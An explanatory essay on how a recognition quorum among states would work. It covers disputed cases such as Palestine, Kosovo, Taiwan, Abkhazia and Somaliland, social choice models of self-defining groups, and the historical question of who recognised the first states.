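# Who counts as a state when states vote on recognition?

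## What is a recognition quorum, and which states are disputed?

A recognition quorum is a rule under which a claim takes effect once a set number or share of states accepts it. The claim might be that a territory is a state, or that a group is a state's rightful government. "Quorum" here refers to how many states must agree, not how many members must be present before a meeting can do business, as it does in a committee. International law has no general rule of this kind, so no set number of recognitions turns a territory into a state. But similar, narrower rules are common. States vote on whom to admit to an organisation, and they write treaties that come into force once enough of them have ratified.

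Recognition is a state's formal acceptance that another entity is a state, or that a given authority is a state's government. Each state decides for itself, at any time and for any reason. Bhutan recognised Croatia only in 2026, 35 years after Croatia proclaimed its independence, although Croatia had been in the United Nations for nearly all of that time. *Diplomatie : pourquoi tant d'États ne reconnaissent-ils toujours pas toutes les républiques post-yougoslaves ?* (Balout, 2026) describes recognition as one of the few diplomatic weapons that small countries have, and one they are quite willing to sell. No office keeps an authoritative register of recognitions, which is a large part of why counts of them so often disagree.

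Recognising a state is different from recognising its government. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, other states still treated Afghanistan as a state but did not accept the Taliban as its government. When Syria changed rulers in December 2024, the Syrian state continued to exist, and the recognitions that Bashar al-Assad's government had granted to other entities remained in effect.

Any quorum needs a threshold and an electorate, which is the list of states whose acceptances or votes count towards it. A count threshold is a fixed number, such as 30 acceptances. A share threshold is a fraction, such as two-thirds, and the rule has to specify whether that is a fraction of the electorate or of the votes cast. Two-thirds of the UN's 193 members is 129 states, but if only 150 members vote yes or no, two-thirds of the votes cast is 100.

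Lawyers have two standard accounts of what recognition does.

On the declaratory view, an entity is a state if it meets certain factual criteria, and recognition only acknowledges that fact. The usual criteria come from Article 1 of the Montevideo Convention, which states of the Americas signed in 1933. They are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. In principle, an entity could meet all four even if no other state recognised it.

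On the constitutive view, recognition is what makes an entity a state. Until others accept it, it may have an army, a currency and a working post office, and still not be a state in law. The view comes with no agreed number of acceptances, so it leaves open whether an entity that forty states recognise is a state for everybody or only for those forty. (Critics also ask who recognised the first states.)

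The two views disagree about Somaliland, which lies in the north of what most governments regard as Somalia. The Standard's *Why Israel's recognition of Somaliland is about political alliances, not legal principles* describes it as a working de facto state, with its own territory, population and government since 1991. Yet no UN member recognised its claim to independence before December 2025. Somaliland therefore has a decent case to have been a state for three decades on the declaratory view, but not on the constitutive view. A recognition quorum fits better with the constitutive view, which needs a number of recognitions that is enough to make a state. Someone who holds the declaratory view can still use a quorum as evidence that an entity meets the criteria, or simply as a rule for allocating seats.

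### The disputed cases in late 2026

A contested state is an entity that claims to be a state and is recognised as one by some states but not others. Taken literally, this definition includes several UN members, such as Israel, which more than two dozen other members don't recognise. The most difficult cases for a quorum are entities that aren't UN members, because nobody can settle the question by pointing to a full UN seat.

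Of these states, Palestine is recognised by by far the most countries. On 22 September 2025 President Emmanuel Macron of France led a summit at the UN on recognising a Palestinian state, and ten countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, recognised it. That brought the number of UN members recognising Palestine to "around 157", more than four-fifths of the membership, according to The Times of Israel's *A year after Western recognition, Palestinians see little progress toward statehood* (2026). In December 2026 an Indonesian co-host of a high-level meeting in The Hague still put the proportion at four in five in The Jakarta Post's *A renewed vision for Palestine* (2026).

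Riyad Mansour, Palestine's envoy to the UN, gave a slightly higher figure of 160 states in July 2026, as reported in El Watan's *مندوب فلسطين بالأمم المتحدة* (2026). Part of the gap may come from recognisers outside the UN, such as the Holy See, but that is a guess. On any of these figures, well over two-thirds of UN members recognise Palestine. Israel and the United States opposed the recognition drive and boycotted the summit, and they object much more to Palestinian statehood than to the count.

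The number of states that recognise Kosovo is disputed. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia on 17 February 2008, and Serbia still considers it part of its territory. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion that the declaration had not violated international law. The opinion isn't binding, and the judges did not decide whether Kosovo was a state. Five members of the European Union (Spain, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia) still do not recognise Kosovo. Albeu's *The five EU countries that do not recognize Kosovo* reports that only Romania's foreign ministry replied when asked whether anything had changed, and it said no. Kenya, Sudan, Syria and the Bahamas recognised Kosovo in 2025. Berisha (2026), reporting for the broadcaster Klan Kosova near the end of the year, found no new recognition in 2026.

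The Romanian news site Gândul reports that 110 UN members recognize Kosovo, but doesn't list them, and Kosovo's government claims a higher figure. Since 2017, beginning with Suriname, Serbia's government has announced a series of withdrawals of recognition, which Kosovo's government disputes. The figure of 110 may therefore not be exact. This uncertainty matters for Kosovo in a way that it doesn't for Palestine, because 110 is only 57% of the UN's membership. If fourteen of the 110 had really withdrawn, Kosovo would have 96, one short of the 97 needed for a majority.

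Taiwan's case began as a dispute over governments after the Chinese civil war, when the People's Republic in Beijing and the Republic of China in Taipei each claimed to be the government of China. Vedomosti's *К чему ведет отзыв признания независимости Абхазии и Южной Осетии Наоэро* (2026) still describes both as considering themselves the only real China, so that no state can recognise both at once. That is a rather dated account of today's politics in Taipei, but in practice states still have to choose, since China's government breaks off relations with any state that recognises Taiwan's.

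Twelve countries had formal ties with Taipei as of 13 October 2026, according to Blanchard's Reuters report *US says it opposes Chinese ‘coercion’, after Belize, Paraguay ministers sanctioned* (2026). Taiwan's foreign ministry used the same total in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Allied nation officials in Taipei to promote carbon credit cooperation* (2026). Eleven are UN members and the other is the Holy See. Honduras ended its ties with Taipei in 2023, and Nauru did so in 2024. China's government calls Taiwan a province with no right to behave like a state, and in October it imposed sanctions on ministers from Paraguay and Belize over their ties with Taipei.

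Few dispute how many states recognize Taiwan, but the number is a poor measure of the island's standing. The United States, its most important backer, has no formal diplomatic relations with it, so a quorum based on formal recognitions would count Belize, which has an embassy there, but not the United States.

Even fewer states recognise Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that most of the world regards as parts of Georgia. Russia recognised both on 26 August 2008, after a five-day war with Georgia. Nicaragua followed ten days later, Venezuela in September 2009, Nauru that December and Syria in May 2018, according to Kommersant's *Государство Науру отказалось от признания независимости Абхазии и Южной Осетии*. Nauru, an island of some eleven thousand people that renamed itself Naoero in 2026, announced on 30 July that it had withdrawn recognition, and gave no reasons. Abkhazia's foreign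 ministry blamed Georgian pressure and bribery. Vedomosti notes that Nauru has more than once agreed to recognise a state in return for money. Only Russia, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Syria still recognise the two regions. The Abkhaz news agency Abkhazia-Inform accepts the figure of four in *АБХАЗИЯ И ЮЖНАЯ ОСЕТИЯ ОБЪЯСНИЛИ УМЕНЬШЕНИЕ ЧИСЛА ПРИЗНАЮЩИХ ИХ СТРАН* (2026). The figure is probably right, since the agency has a motive to report more.

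The count also depends on whether a state can withdraw recognition. Kan Tania, an official of the Abkhaz foreign ministry, argues in Apsnypress' *Кан Тания* (2026) that recognition is "unconditional and irrevocable". Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention uses the same words, which gives his position some legal support. If he is right, Nauru still counts, and so does Tuvalu, a Pacific island state that, according to Vedomosti, also established relations with the two regions and later reversed its decision. The total is then at least six. Governments mostly act as though he is wrong. Fakti.bg's *Kaja Kallas calls on Syria to withdraw its recognition of Donbas* reports that Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wants Syria's new government to withdraw its recognition of both regions as part of a renewed relationship with the EU, so she presumably thinks withdrawal is possible. Syria had not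 done so by 4 December 2026, when the American congressman Joe Wilson was still urging it to, according to Apsny.ge's *Джо Уилсон призвал Сирию отозвать признание Абхазии и Цхинвали* (2026).

Vanuatu, another Pacific island state, is a less clear case. Kommersant reports that Russian and foreign media announced in May 2011 that Vanuatu had recognized the two regions, and that Vanuatu's representatives then repeatedly denied it. According to Vedomosti, Vanuatu established relations in 2009 and reversed itself two years later. These accounts conflict, even though whether a particular government accepted a particular claim is about as simple a question as a quorum could pose.

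Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991. Israel recognised it on 26 December 2025 and was still the only UN member to have done so by 2 November 2026, when Africanews' *Israel’s first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026) appeared. Somalia's government continues to claim the territory. The African Union, the Arab League and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation criticised Israel's decision, and the United States still treats Somaliland as part of Somalia, as JNS's *Israeli envoy becomes world’s first ambassador to Somaliland* (2026) notes. Somaliland's leaders were worried about an Israeli election in the autumn, so they sought, and reportedly got, a promise that recognition would continue under a new government. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't* attributes this story to the Israeli broadcaster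 KAN.

Somaliland, a former British protectorate, was independent for five days in the summer of 1960 before it merged with the former Italian colony to its south. According to an opinion piece, allAfrica's *Somalia*, 35 countries recognised it during those days. Somaliland would therefore have met a threshold of 30 recognitions in 1960, but it is 29 short today unless the old recognitions survived the merger. Most lawyers would presumably say that they lapsed. But Somaliland's government presents 1991 as the recovery of the independence of 1960, so the question is reasonable, and a bare rule of "30 acceptances" doesn't settle it.

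A rule that requires "a majority of states" leaves open which states to count. A majority is 97 of the 193 UN members, or 98 of 195 if we include Palestine and the Holy See, which are UN observer states. Adding Kosovo, Taiwan, Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Somaliland makes it 101 of 200. The threshold barely changes, but each added entity also gets a vote. Taiwan recognised Kosovo in 2008, and Abkhazia and South Ossetia recognise each other, but these recognitions count only if the entities that gave them are states. Existing states can't supply an agreed list because they recognise different entities. Israel recognises Kosovo and Somaliland but not Palestine, while Syria recognises Kosovo and, for now, Abkhazia.

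## What goes wrong when the voters decide who the voters are?

Suppose that only thirteen entities in the world claim to be states. Ten are undisputed, meaning that all thirteen accept them as states. The other three are contested. All three accept themselves and each other, but only four of the ten undisputed states accept them, and the other six do not. Now a government, G, asks for recognition. The six states that reject the contested three support G. The four that accept them oppose G, and the contested three would also vote against it.

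A simple majority decides both questions. If only the ten vote, the contested states fail to get seats, 4 votes to 6, and G wins recognition, 6 to 4. If all thirteen vote, the contested states keep their seats, 7 to 6, and G fails to win recognition, 6 to 7.

No state changed its mind between the two counts. Neither list is improper, at least by the obvious test, which is to ask the voters on it who the voters should be. The list of ten and the list of thirteen are both self-confirming, meaning that the members of each, voting under the rule, would approve exactly that list. G's lawyers and the lawyers on the other side can therefore both truthfully say that the electorate reviewed its own membership and upheld it.

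Everybody accepts that the ten are states, but that doesn't justify letting only the ten decide. Only six entities think the ten are the *only* states, and six is a majority if ten vote but not if thirteen do. Whether six is enough therefore depends on who counts as a state, which is the question we started with.

The three contested states also have to be admitted together. If the ten let one of them vote provisionally, the eleven voters split 5 to 6 on seating it, and it loses. With two provisional members the vote is 6 to 6, which isn't a majority. With all three it is 7 to 6 in favor. So the list of thirteen would survive if it were already in place, but the ten can't reach it by provisionally adding one or two members at a time.

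### Self-confirming lists

For any list S, let F(S) be the set of entities that enough members of S accept. F is just the act of holding the vote: an electorate goes in, and a list of approved states comes out. A list is self-confirming when F(S) = S. To keep things simple, assume that every entity has fixed opinions about all the others and doesn't revise them when the list changes. (Real governments are less steady, as Nauru has shown.)

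Take a count threshold first. In the example, each undisputed state gets an acceptance from every member of S. Each contested state gets one only from those members of S that belong to the friendly four or the contested three. Working through the possible thresholds gives this:

| Acceptances needed | Self-confirming lists |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | nobody; all thirteen |
| 5 to 7 | nobody; the ten; all thirteen |
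| 8 to 10 | nobody; the ten |
| 11 to 13 | nobody |

The list of ten and the list of thirteen are both possible only when the threshold is 5, 6 or 7, because the contested states have four acceptances without their own votes and seven with them. At 4 or below, the votes of the four friendly states are enough to seat the three, and at 8 or above, the three fall short even when they vote for themselves. Moving the threshold outside the range of 5 to 7 therefore removes the ambiguity in this case, but anyone who knows the states' opinions can predict which list the new threshold will produce.

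The bottom row, with a threshold of 11, gives an odd result. When all thirteen entities vote, the ten undisputed states get thirteen acceptances each and qualify, while the three contested states get seven each and are dropped. At the next vote the ten fail too, because without the contested states' votes they get only ten acceptances each.

The table shows two separate faults. The first is that "nobody" appears in every row. An empty list has no members to accept anyone, so the vote approves nobody, however often it is repeated. A quorum can maintain a list of states, but the first list, the founding list, has to come from outside the rule. The second fault is that two lists with members on them may both confirm themselves, as in the row for 5 to 7, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. A founding list solves the first problem, but the choice between rival lists then becomes a dispute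 over what the founding list should be.

There may also be no list that confirms itself. This can't happen with a count threshold, because adding members to S can add acceptances but can't take any away. An entity that gets through on a short list therefore also gets through on any longer list that contains the short one. In symbols, if S ⊆ T then F(S) ⊆ F(T), which means that F is monotone. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, F then has a smallest and a largest fixed point, which here are the smallest and largest self-confirming lists.

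For a finite number of entities, the proof starts with a vote by N, the set of all claimants. F(N) can't be larger than N. Because F is monotone, F(F(N)) can't be larger than F(N), and so on, so the list shrinks or stays the same in every round. N is finite, so the list eventually stops changing, and it is then self-confirming. It also contains every other self-confirming list. If S = F(S), then S lies inside N, so S also lies inside F(N), F(F(N)) and every later list. The same procedure started from the empty list finds the smallest self-confirming list, and it stops at once because the empty list is already self-confirming.

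The theorem guarantees that a self-confirming list exists, but that list may be empty. In the example, with a threshold of 11, even the largest self-confirming list is empty.

The largest list has some appeal as the official answer because it is unique and anybody who knows the acceptances can work it out by seating every claimant, striking off those that fall short, and repeating until nobody else drops out. But in the example, with a threshold between 5 and 7, this procedure picks the list of thirteen and defeats G, so the six will not regard it as neutral. It also favours cliques. If the threshold is 30, any thirty entities that accept one another are on the largest list, even if nobody else accepts them. This matters a good deal if a country can create such entities for itself.

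With a share threshold, the guarantee disappears. A longer list supplies more voters but also raises the number of acceptances a claimant needs, so F is no longer monotone. Suppose two entities, A and B, each accept only the other, and the threshold is at least two-thirds. If either votes alone, it approves the other but not itself. If both vote, each has one acceptance out of two, so neither is approved. The result for the remaining list, the empty one, depends on how one reads the rule. Two-thirds of zero is zero, and A and B each have zero acceptances, so on a literal reading the empty list approves both and no list is self-confirming. On a more sensible reading, the empty list approves nobody and is the only self-confirming list. Under a count threshold of one acceptance, by contrast, A and B voting together would approve both A and B.

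The list of voters may never settle, even if every contested state accepts its own claim. Suppose there are nine undisputed states and five contested ones, and recognition requires a simple majority. Five of the nine accept each contested state. Each contested state also accepts itself and one other, in a ring, so that the first accepts the second, the second accepts the third, and so on until the fifth accepts the first. When only the nine vote, each contested state wins by 5 to 4, and all five are admitted. When all fourteen vote, each contested state has its five original supporters, its own vote and one neighbour's vote. Seven of fourteen is a tie, so all five lose their seats, and the nine then vote to readmit them. Checking every combination of the five shows that no list in between is stable either. The nine always keep their seats, but the electorate for any other question depends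 on when in this cycle the question is put to a vote.

### A model of groups that identify their own members

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has a model for almost exactly this problem. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997) introduced it in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* for groups whose membership depends on what people think. If Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, someone has to determine who is a Sikh. Israel's Law of Return likewise requires someone to determine who is a Jew. Later work extends the idea beyond people. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, mention countries, although their example sorts them by eco-friendliness.

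The model has a set N of n individuals. Each individual names the members of N that it thinks belong to the group, and may or may not name itself. A rule then turns these n opinions into one official group. The individuals are both voters and candidates, so the model suits a recognition quorum.

Kasher and Rubinstein lay down conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy and ask which rules satisfy all of them. Five of the conditions concern us:

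- Consensus: anyone whom everybody accepts is in, and anyone whom nobody accepts is out.
- Symmetry: two individuals whose positions in the pattern of opinions are alike get the same treatment.
- Monotonicity: gaining an acceptance never costs a member its place.
- Independence: whether an individual is in depends only on the opinions about that individual and on who else is in.
- The liberal principle: if somebody claims to belong, the group isn't empty, and if somebody denies belonging, the group isn't everybody.

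They prove that only the "liberal" rule, under which an individual is in if and only if it says so, meets all five conditions. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, later showed that three of the conditions (symmetry, independence and the liberal principle) are enough to single out this rule. Applied to states, the rule would grant statehood to any entity that claims it, including Somaliland and Abkhazia.

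An ordinary count threshold of two or more meets the first four conditions but violates the liberal principle, because if one entity accepts itself and there are no other acceptances, nobody is admitted. The liberal principle therefore both separates a quorum from self-declaration and rules out the empty start. Fioravanti and Tohmé find that strengthening this part of the principle doesn't help. They require the group to be non-empty whenever anyone accepts anyone, including themselves. Together with consensus, monotonicity and a stricter form of independence, that leaves only the rule that admits everyone whom at least one individual accepts, which is a threshold of one.

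Whether this is a reason to give up the liberal principle depends on what kind of group states are. Kasher and Rubinstein think that fairness may require some self-determination for political groups but not for professional ones. A claim to statehood is political, but it also places duties on everybody else, and in that respect it is like a claim to be a surgeon. Kasher and Rubinstein call the exercise purely logical and suggest that a reader who dislikes the liberal rule should look for the condition to reject.

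They also have an impossibility theorem, which Saporiti (2011) proves directly in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*. It applies when the official group must always include someone and always leave someone out. If such a rule satisfies consensus and each individual's place depends only on the opinions about that individual, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's opinion decides who belongs. The theorem need not apply to recognition, because a list of states must include someone but doesn't have to exclude anyone. Majority voting escapes the theorem because it sometimes admits everyone. For example, if three voters each name a different pair of the three, all three get a majority.

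### Between self-declaration and majority

Many rules lie between letting each claimant decide for itself and putting every claim to a majority. Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *Between liberalism and democracy*, call them consent rules. A consent rule is usually formulated with two quotas, s and t. An individual that accepts itself is a member if at least s individuals, including itself, accept it. An individual that rejects itself is not a member if at least t individuals, including itself, reject it. When s and t are both 1, each individual decides for itself, which is the liberal rule.

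All thirteen entities in the example accept themselves, so only s matters. If all thirteen take part, they are all seated when s is 7 or lower, and only the ten are seated when s is higher. These numbers match the table of thresholds because a consent rule here means calculating F(N) once and stopping. The rule has no step for checking whether the resulting group would approve itself. With s = 11, each of the ten is seated with thirteen votes, three of which come from entities that the same count excludes.

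Samet and Schmeidler require that the quotas s and t add up to at most n + 2, because otherwise a state could gain a seat by denying that it is a state. Suppose there are thirteen entities and both quotas are 9. A contested state with seven acceptances, including its own, stays out. If it then announces that it isn't a state, it has seven rejections, fewer than the nine needed to exclude it, so the rule seats it.

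In *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, the working paper that preceded the article, Samet and Schmeidler (1998) offer two ways to make sense of the seemingly circular claim that Hobbits should decide who is a Hobbit. The first is to use the rule to pick the group, then let the outsiders change their opinions about the insiders. If only Hobbits define Hobbits, the group should stay the same. The second is to use the rule again on the same opinions, but with the judge and the judged swapped in each one, to pick out who counts as a definer of Hobbits. The definers and the Hobbits should then be the same individuals.

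The s = 11 case fails the first test. If the three outsiders withdraw their acceptances, the ten drop from thirteen acceptances each to ten and lose their places. Either test, combined with three further conditions, eliminates every rule except the liberal one. Under those conditions, requiring that members alone decide who the members are, which sounds like a way to protect the existing club of states, leaves only a rule under which anybody can join.

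The result depends heavily on the further conditions, though. Monotonicity is hard to object to. Duality requires that asking "who is in?" and asking "who is out?" give the same answer. A two-thirds quorum fails this condition. If half the voters accept an entity, there is no two-thirds majority for or against its being a state, and the rule treats it as not a state until it reaches the quorum. A recognition quorum that puts the burden of proof on the claimant violates duality by design.

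The remaining condition is independence in its strict form, under which only opinions about a claimant can affect whether it qualifies. States have good reason to doubt this condition, because how much Taiwan's acceptance of Kosovo should count depends on what other states think of Taiwan. Samet and Schmeidler concede that independence doesn't fit rules in which opinions first determine who the judges are and the judges then determine who qualifies. The theorem therefore shows only that a rule that passes one of the Hobbit tests without admitting every claimant must violate one of the other conditions.

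### Building the group step by step

Two well-known rules do give up independence. Both begin with a small group and let it grow.

The consensus-start-respecting rule, which goes back to Kasher, starts with the individuals whom everybody in N accepts. It then adds anyone whom at least one current member accepts, and repeats this until nobody is left to add. The liberal-start-respecting rule starts with the individuals who accept themselves and grows in the same way.

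If all thirteen entities in the example take part, the consensus start contains ten of them. Four of those ten accept the three contested states, and acceptance by one would have been enough, so the group grows to thirteen. The self-acceptance start contains all thirteen from the beginning.

So after the start, both rules in effect have a threshold of one. Russia's acceptance would be enough to seat Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and Israel's would be enough for Somaliland. Junker (2022), in *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification*, notes that the two rules often produce either an empty group or a very large one. Neither outcome is much use as a list of states.

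The empty result comes from the consensus start, which is extremely fragile. If a fourteenth entity takes part and accepts nobody, no state has everybody's acceptance. The start is then empty, with no members to add anyone else, so nobody counts as a state. Slow recognition can do part of the same damage without any hostility. Bhutan's delay in recognizing Croatia would by itself have kept Croatia out of a consensus start for decades.

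Kasher and Rubinstein also describe a stricter version, which starts with the states that everybody accepts and then adds only those that accept themselves and are accepted by all current members. In the example it admits only the ten, because six of them refuse the contested states. This version has the awkward side effect that a state can lose its own place by recognising another, as a slight adaptation of one of their examples shows. State 1 accepts all three states, while states 2 and 3 each accept only themselves and state 1. Everybody accepts state 1, so it forms the start, and it brings in the other two. If state 3 also recognises state 2, everybody accepts state 2, so it joins the start, and its refusal of state 3 then keeps state 3 out.

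Junker points out that the wording of this stricter version is ambiguous when the starting group is empty. It could mean that nobody gets in, or that everyone who accepts themselves gets in, since with no members to object they have the agreement of "all" the members. This is the same puzzle as two-thirds of zero. The hostile newcomer causes it to arise, and the group then goes from ten members to either none or thirteen, depending on the reading.

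The table below runs the example through these rules. The newcomer in the last column accepts nobody, itself included, and nobody accepts it.

| Who gets in | The ten take part | All thirteen take part | The thirteen and a hostile newcomer take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who accepts itself | the ten | all thirteen | all thirteen |
| Anyone with 7 acceptances | the ten | all thirteen | all thirteen |
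| Anyone with 8 acceptances | the ten | the ten | the ten |
| Anyone whom more than half accept | the ten | all thirteen | the ten |
| Anyone whom everybody accepts | the ten | the ten | nobody |
| Consensus start, then anyone whom one member accepts | the ten | all thirteen | nobody |
| Self-acceptance start, then anyone whom one member accepts | the ten | all thirteen | all thirteen |
| Consensus start, then self-accepting entities whom all members accept | the ten | the ten | nobody, or all thirteen |

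The rules give more similar results here than they usually would, because the opinions in the example are so tidy. In *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification*, Junker (2022) works through a case with five individuals and less orderly opinions. The liberal rule picks individuals 1, 3 and 4. The consent rule with s = 1 and t = 2 adds individual 2, and the one with s = 2 and t = 1 picks only 1 and 3. The consensus start contains only individual 3, who brings in 2, who brings in 5. The self-acceptance start leads to a group of all five. The same opinions produce five different groups, and only individual 3 is in all of them.

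### What adding participants can change

In *How hard is it to control a group?*, Yang and Dimitrov (2016) ask how far an outsider can steer the result by changing who takes part. In their version of control by adding individuals, some individuals take part from the start and others wait in a pool. Everyone's opinions, including those of people in the pool, are already fixed. The outsider wants certain of the original participants to end up in the group, and may add up to k individuals from the pool to bring this about.

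Adding newcomers never works under consent rules with s = 1. Self-acceptance is enough to get in, so anyone who is out has denied its own membership and has at least t rejections, which newcomers can't take away. Adding newcomers can work if s is 2 or more, and under both step-by-step rules. But Yang and Dimitrov prove that in all these cases, finding out whether a suitable set of newcomers exists is NP-hard. This roughly means that nobody knows a method that is quick on every large instance, and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

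An outsider might instead want to push a member out by adding newcomers. Junker's survey shows that this can't work under a consent rule with t = 1, or under the rule with the self-acceptance start, where the chain of acceptances that brought a member in is still there after the newcomers arrive. Under any consent rule, a member that accepts itself is safe, because it already has its s acceptances and newcomers don't cancel them. Only members that deny their own membership are at risk, and few claimants to statehood do that. This is the monotonicity of F again. The consensus start doesn't protect members in this way, as the example of the hostile newcomer showed.

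These results assume that the quotas stay fixed when new individuals join, so they apply to count thresholds but not to share thresholds. In the table, the contested states remain members after the newcomer joins if the quota is fixed at seven, but not under a simple majority, because seven acceptances out of fourteen is only half. A newcomer that accepts nobody can therefore unseat members under a share threshold just by being counted.

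The computational hardness probably gives very little protection when the voters are states. It concerns the worst case as the numbers grow, and there aren't many plausible new states. If the pool contains twenty candidates and the outsider can bring in at most three, there are only 1,350 combinations to try, which a computer can do almost instantly. The problem also gets easier when the outsider has only a few favourites. For both step-by-step rules, *Group Control for Procedural Rules* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2022) gives methods whose running time doubles with each extra favourite but grows only moderately with the number of individuals. The paper also shows that limiting the number of additions doesn't make the problem easy in the same way, so an outsider that wanted to add dozens of newcomers might still need a lot of computation.

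Besides, much of the difficulty comes from finding newcomers with the right opinions. Under a consent rule, an outsider with a single favourite can bring in whoever accepts it. With several favourites, each newcomer may accept some and reject others, so the outsider has to find a combination of newcomers that covers them all. A country that created its own newcomers could skip this search because it would also choose their opinions.

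These models all take their initial set of individuals as given. Kasher and Rubinstein begin with the individuals in "a given society", and Yang and Dimitrov begin with a list of participants and a pool. For people this is usually harmless, because even those who disagree about who is a Sikh can agree on who is a person. With states, the parties dispute the initial set itself. If only the ten take part, every rule in the table produces the ten, and most of the disagreement appears only once the contested states are in N. But participants in the model are both voters and candidates, so putting a contested state into N to consider its claim also gives it a vote. Samet and Schmeidler briefly consider a more general model in which one set of voters judges a different set of candidates. That would let the ten judge the three without letting the three vote, but someone would first have to decide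 that the ten are the judges.

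## Who recognised the first states?

In 1822 the United States recognised the states that had broken away from Spain in South America. On the constitutive view, it had the standing to do so because France had recognised it in 1778 and Britain in 1782. But no state had done the same for France. Oppenheim (1912), who gives all three dates in *International Law*, holds that France had been the same legal person for as long as there had been a law of nations. Tracing recognition back from each state to the one that recognised it eventually leads to a state that, like France, no other state had recognised.

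Critics of the constitutive view turn this into a proof. Suppose that:

- an entity becomes a state only when a state recognises it;
- whoever does the recognising must already be a state;
- there was once a time before any states existed.

Together, these claims imply that nobody could have given the first recognition, so there are no states today. This is the same result as the empty list in the voting model. But there are states, so at least one of the claims must be false. The third is hard to reject, because Oppenheim himself thought international law was barely four hundred years old.

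"State" in this proof has to mean a legal person, something that holds rights and duties under international law. Kilibarda (2024), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, knows of no author who claims that recognition creates a state in any other sense. A country can have an army and collect taxes before any other state recognises it, so the constitutive view allows that sixteenth-century France existed even if it was not yet a legal person. But if only existing legal persons can confer legal personality, there was nobody to confer it on the first states.

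### Founders and later entrants

Oppenheim writes that a state becomes an international person "through recognition only and exclusively", but a few lines earlier he makes an exception for the original members of what he calls the Family of Nations. He counts these states as members because the law of nations grew up among them through custom and treaties, and says the rest became members when the existing ones recognised them.

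The original members were "the old Christian States of Western Europe". New Christian states in Europe joined them as they appeared, followed by Christian states elsewhere (the American republics, Liberia and Haiti). The Ottoman Empire joined by the Treaty of Paris in 1856. Oppenheim thought Japan's membership had been beyond doubt since the end of the nineteenth century. The Congo Free State was a member from the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 until it merged into Belgium in 1908.

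To join the family of nations, a state had to be civilised and in constant contact with the members, agree to be bound by international law, and have the members' consent. Oppenheim considered Persia, Siam, China, Morocco and Abyssinia civilised, and Abyssinia was even Christian. But he thought their governments and peoples could not yet carry out international law fully, so he counted them as members for only some purposes. Members dealt with outsiders at their discretion, and he admitted that their practice was frequently "arbitrary and barbarous". He evidently placed Native Americans outside the family too, since he added that the United States applied the rules of international law to them as far as possible.

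Kilibarda's history of the debate helps to explain why Oppenheim already had a set of founders to work with. Early declaratory writers wanted to explain what statehood and independence were, while constitutive writers wanted to explain how a legal system that began as European and Christian came to include anybody else. For that purpose, they could treat those who were there at the start as the founders.

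Oppenheim's exception stops the regress, and it is more defensible than it looks, because the founders of a club don't need the club to elect them. The first states became founders by dealing with one another for a long time, making treaties and coming to follow the same customs. But China also had treaties and full diplomatic relations with the Western states, and it took part in the Hague Peace Conferences. Oppenheim therefore needs a reason why such dealings were enough for the founders but not for China. His reason is the test of civilisation, which the founders never had to pass.

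A quorum could copy this answer by adopting a founding list, but the list would need names and a date, and there are none for a law that "grew up gradually". Russia, for example, was one of the powers that admitted the Ottoman Empire in 1856. It isn't in Western Europe, so on Oppenheim's scheme it must have joined at some point before then, and an earlier vote would have raised the question of whether Russia was a member yet.

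The admission of new members is just as vague. Oppenheim requires the consent of the states that have formed the family so far, apparently all of them, but he allows this consent to be tacit. Only six states expressly admitted the Ottoman Empire: France, Austria, Britain, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia. As further evidence of its membership, he notes that every general congress since then had invited it. That may be enough for a textbook, but to apply a quorum, somebody would have to decide whether the silence of all the other states counted as acceptance.

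### States that begin together

Another solution is to reject the second claim, that the recogniser must already be a state. Chen (1951), in *The International Law of Recognition*, attributes such an answer to the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti. On his account, agreements create the rules of international law, so that law has subjects as soon as the first agreement is made. Recognition is one such agreement. Two communities that recognise each other therefore become legal persons at the same time, and neither needs to have been a state already.

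The first states were a pair that recognised each other, with neither going first, like A and B in the voting model. If one acceptance is enough to count as a state, the list of A and B confirms itself because each accepts the other.

This removes the regress for the parties, but it doesn't explain why their agreement binds them. Anzilotti takes as given the old maxim *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). The first pair can't have created that rule by agreeing to it, because their agreement would have had no force without it. So at least one rule of law must have existed before there was anybody for it to bind.

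It is also easy to find two entities that recognise each other, such as Abkhazia and South Ossetia. If mutual recognition was enough to make the first two states, it should be enough for these two, even without Russia's recognition. A defender of Anzilotti can reply that the agreement makes them states only for each other, which is close to Hans Kelsen's view that an entity is a state only in relation to those that recognise it. That reply is consistent, but it is of little use for a quorum, because counting acceptances requires a rule for whose acceptances count for everybody.

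The regress would probably not have troubled the lawyers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Bartelson (2016) argues in *Recognition* that they thought the international order came before the states in it, whereas modern doctrine assumes that states build that order. They defined a state by its relations with others. For Alberico Gentili, writing in 1598, the important relation was enmity, since war in the legal sense is a contest between equals. Richard Zouche, an English judge writing in 1650, also included friendship, which depended on having made agreements.

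The view that relations come before states is hard to maintain, though. Gentili, borrowing from Cicero, says an enemy is someone who "has a state, a senate, a treasury", along with united citizens and some basis for a peace treaty. We then have to identify states by their enemies and enemies by whether they have a state, which is circular. In Bartelson's account, the Swiss lawyer Emer de Vattel, writing in 1758, combined statehood and relations more easily. Vattel held that a nation that governs itself is sovereign without anyone's approval, but that resident ministers and constant negotiations had turned Europe's sovereigns into "a kind of republic".

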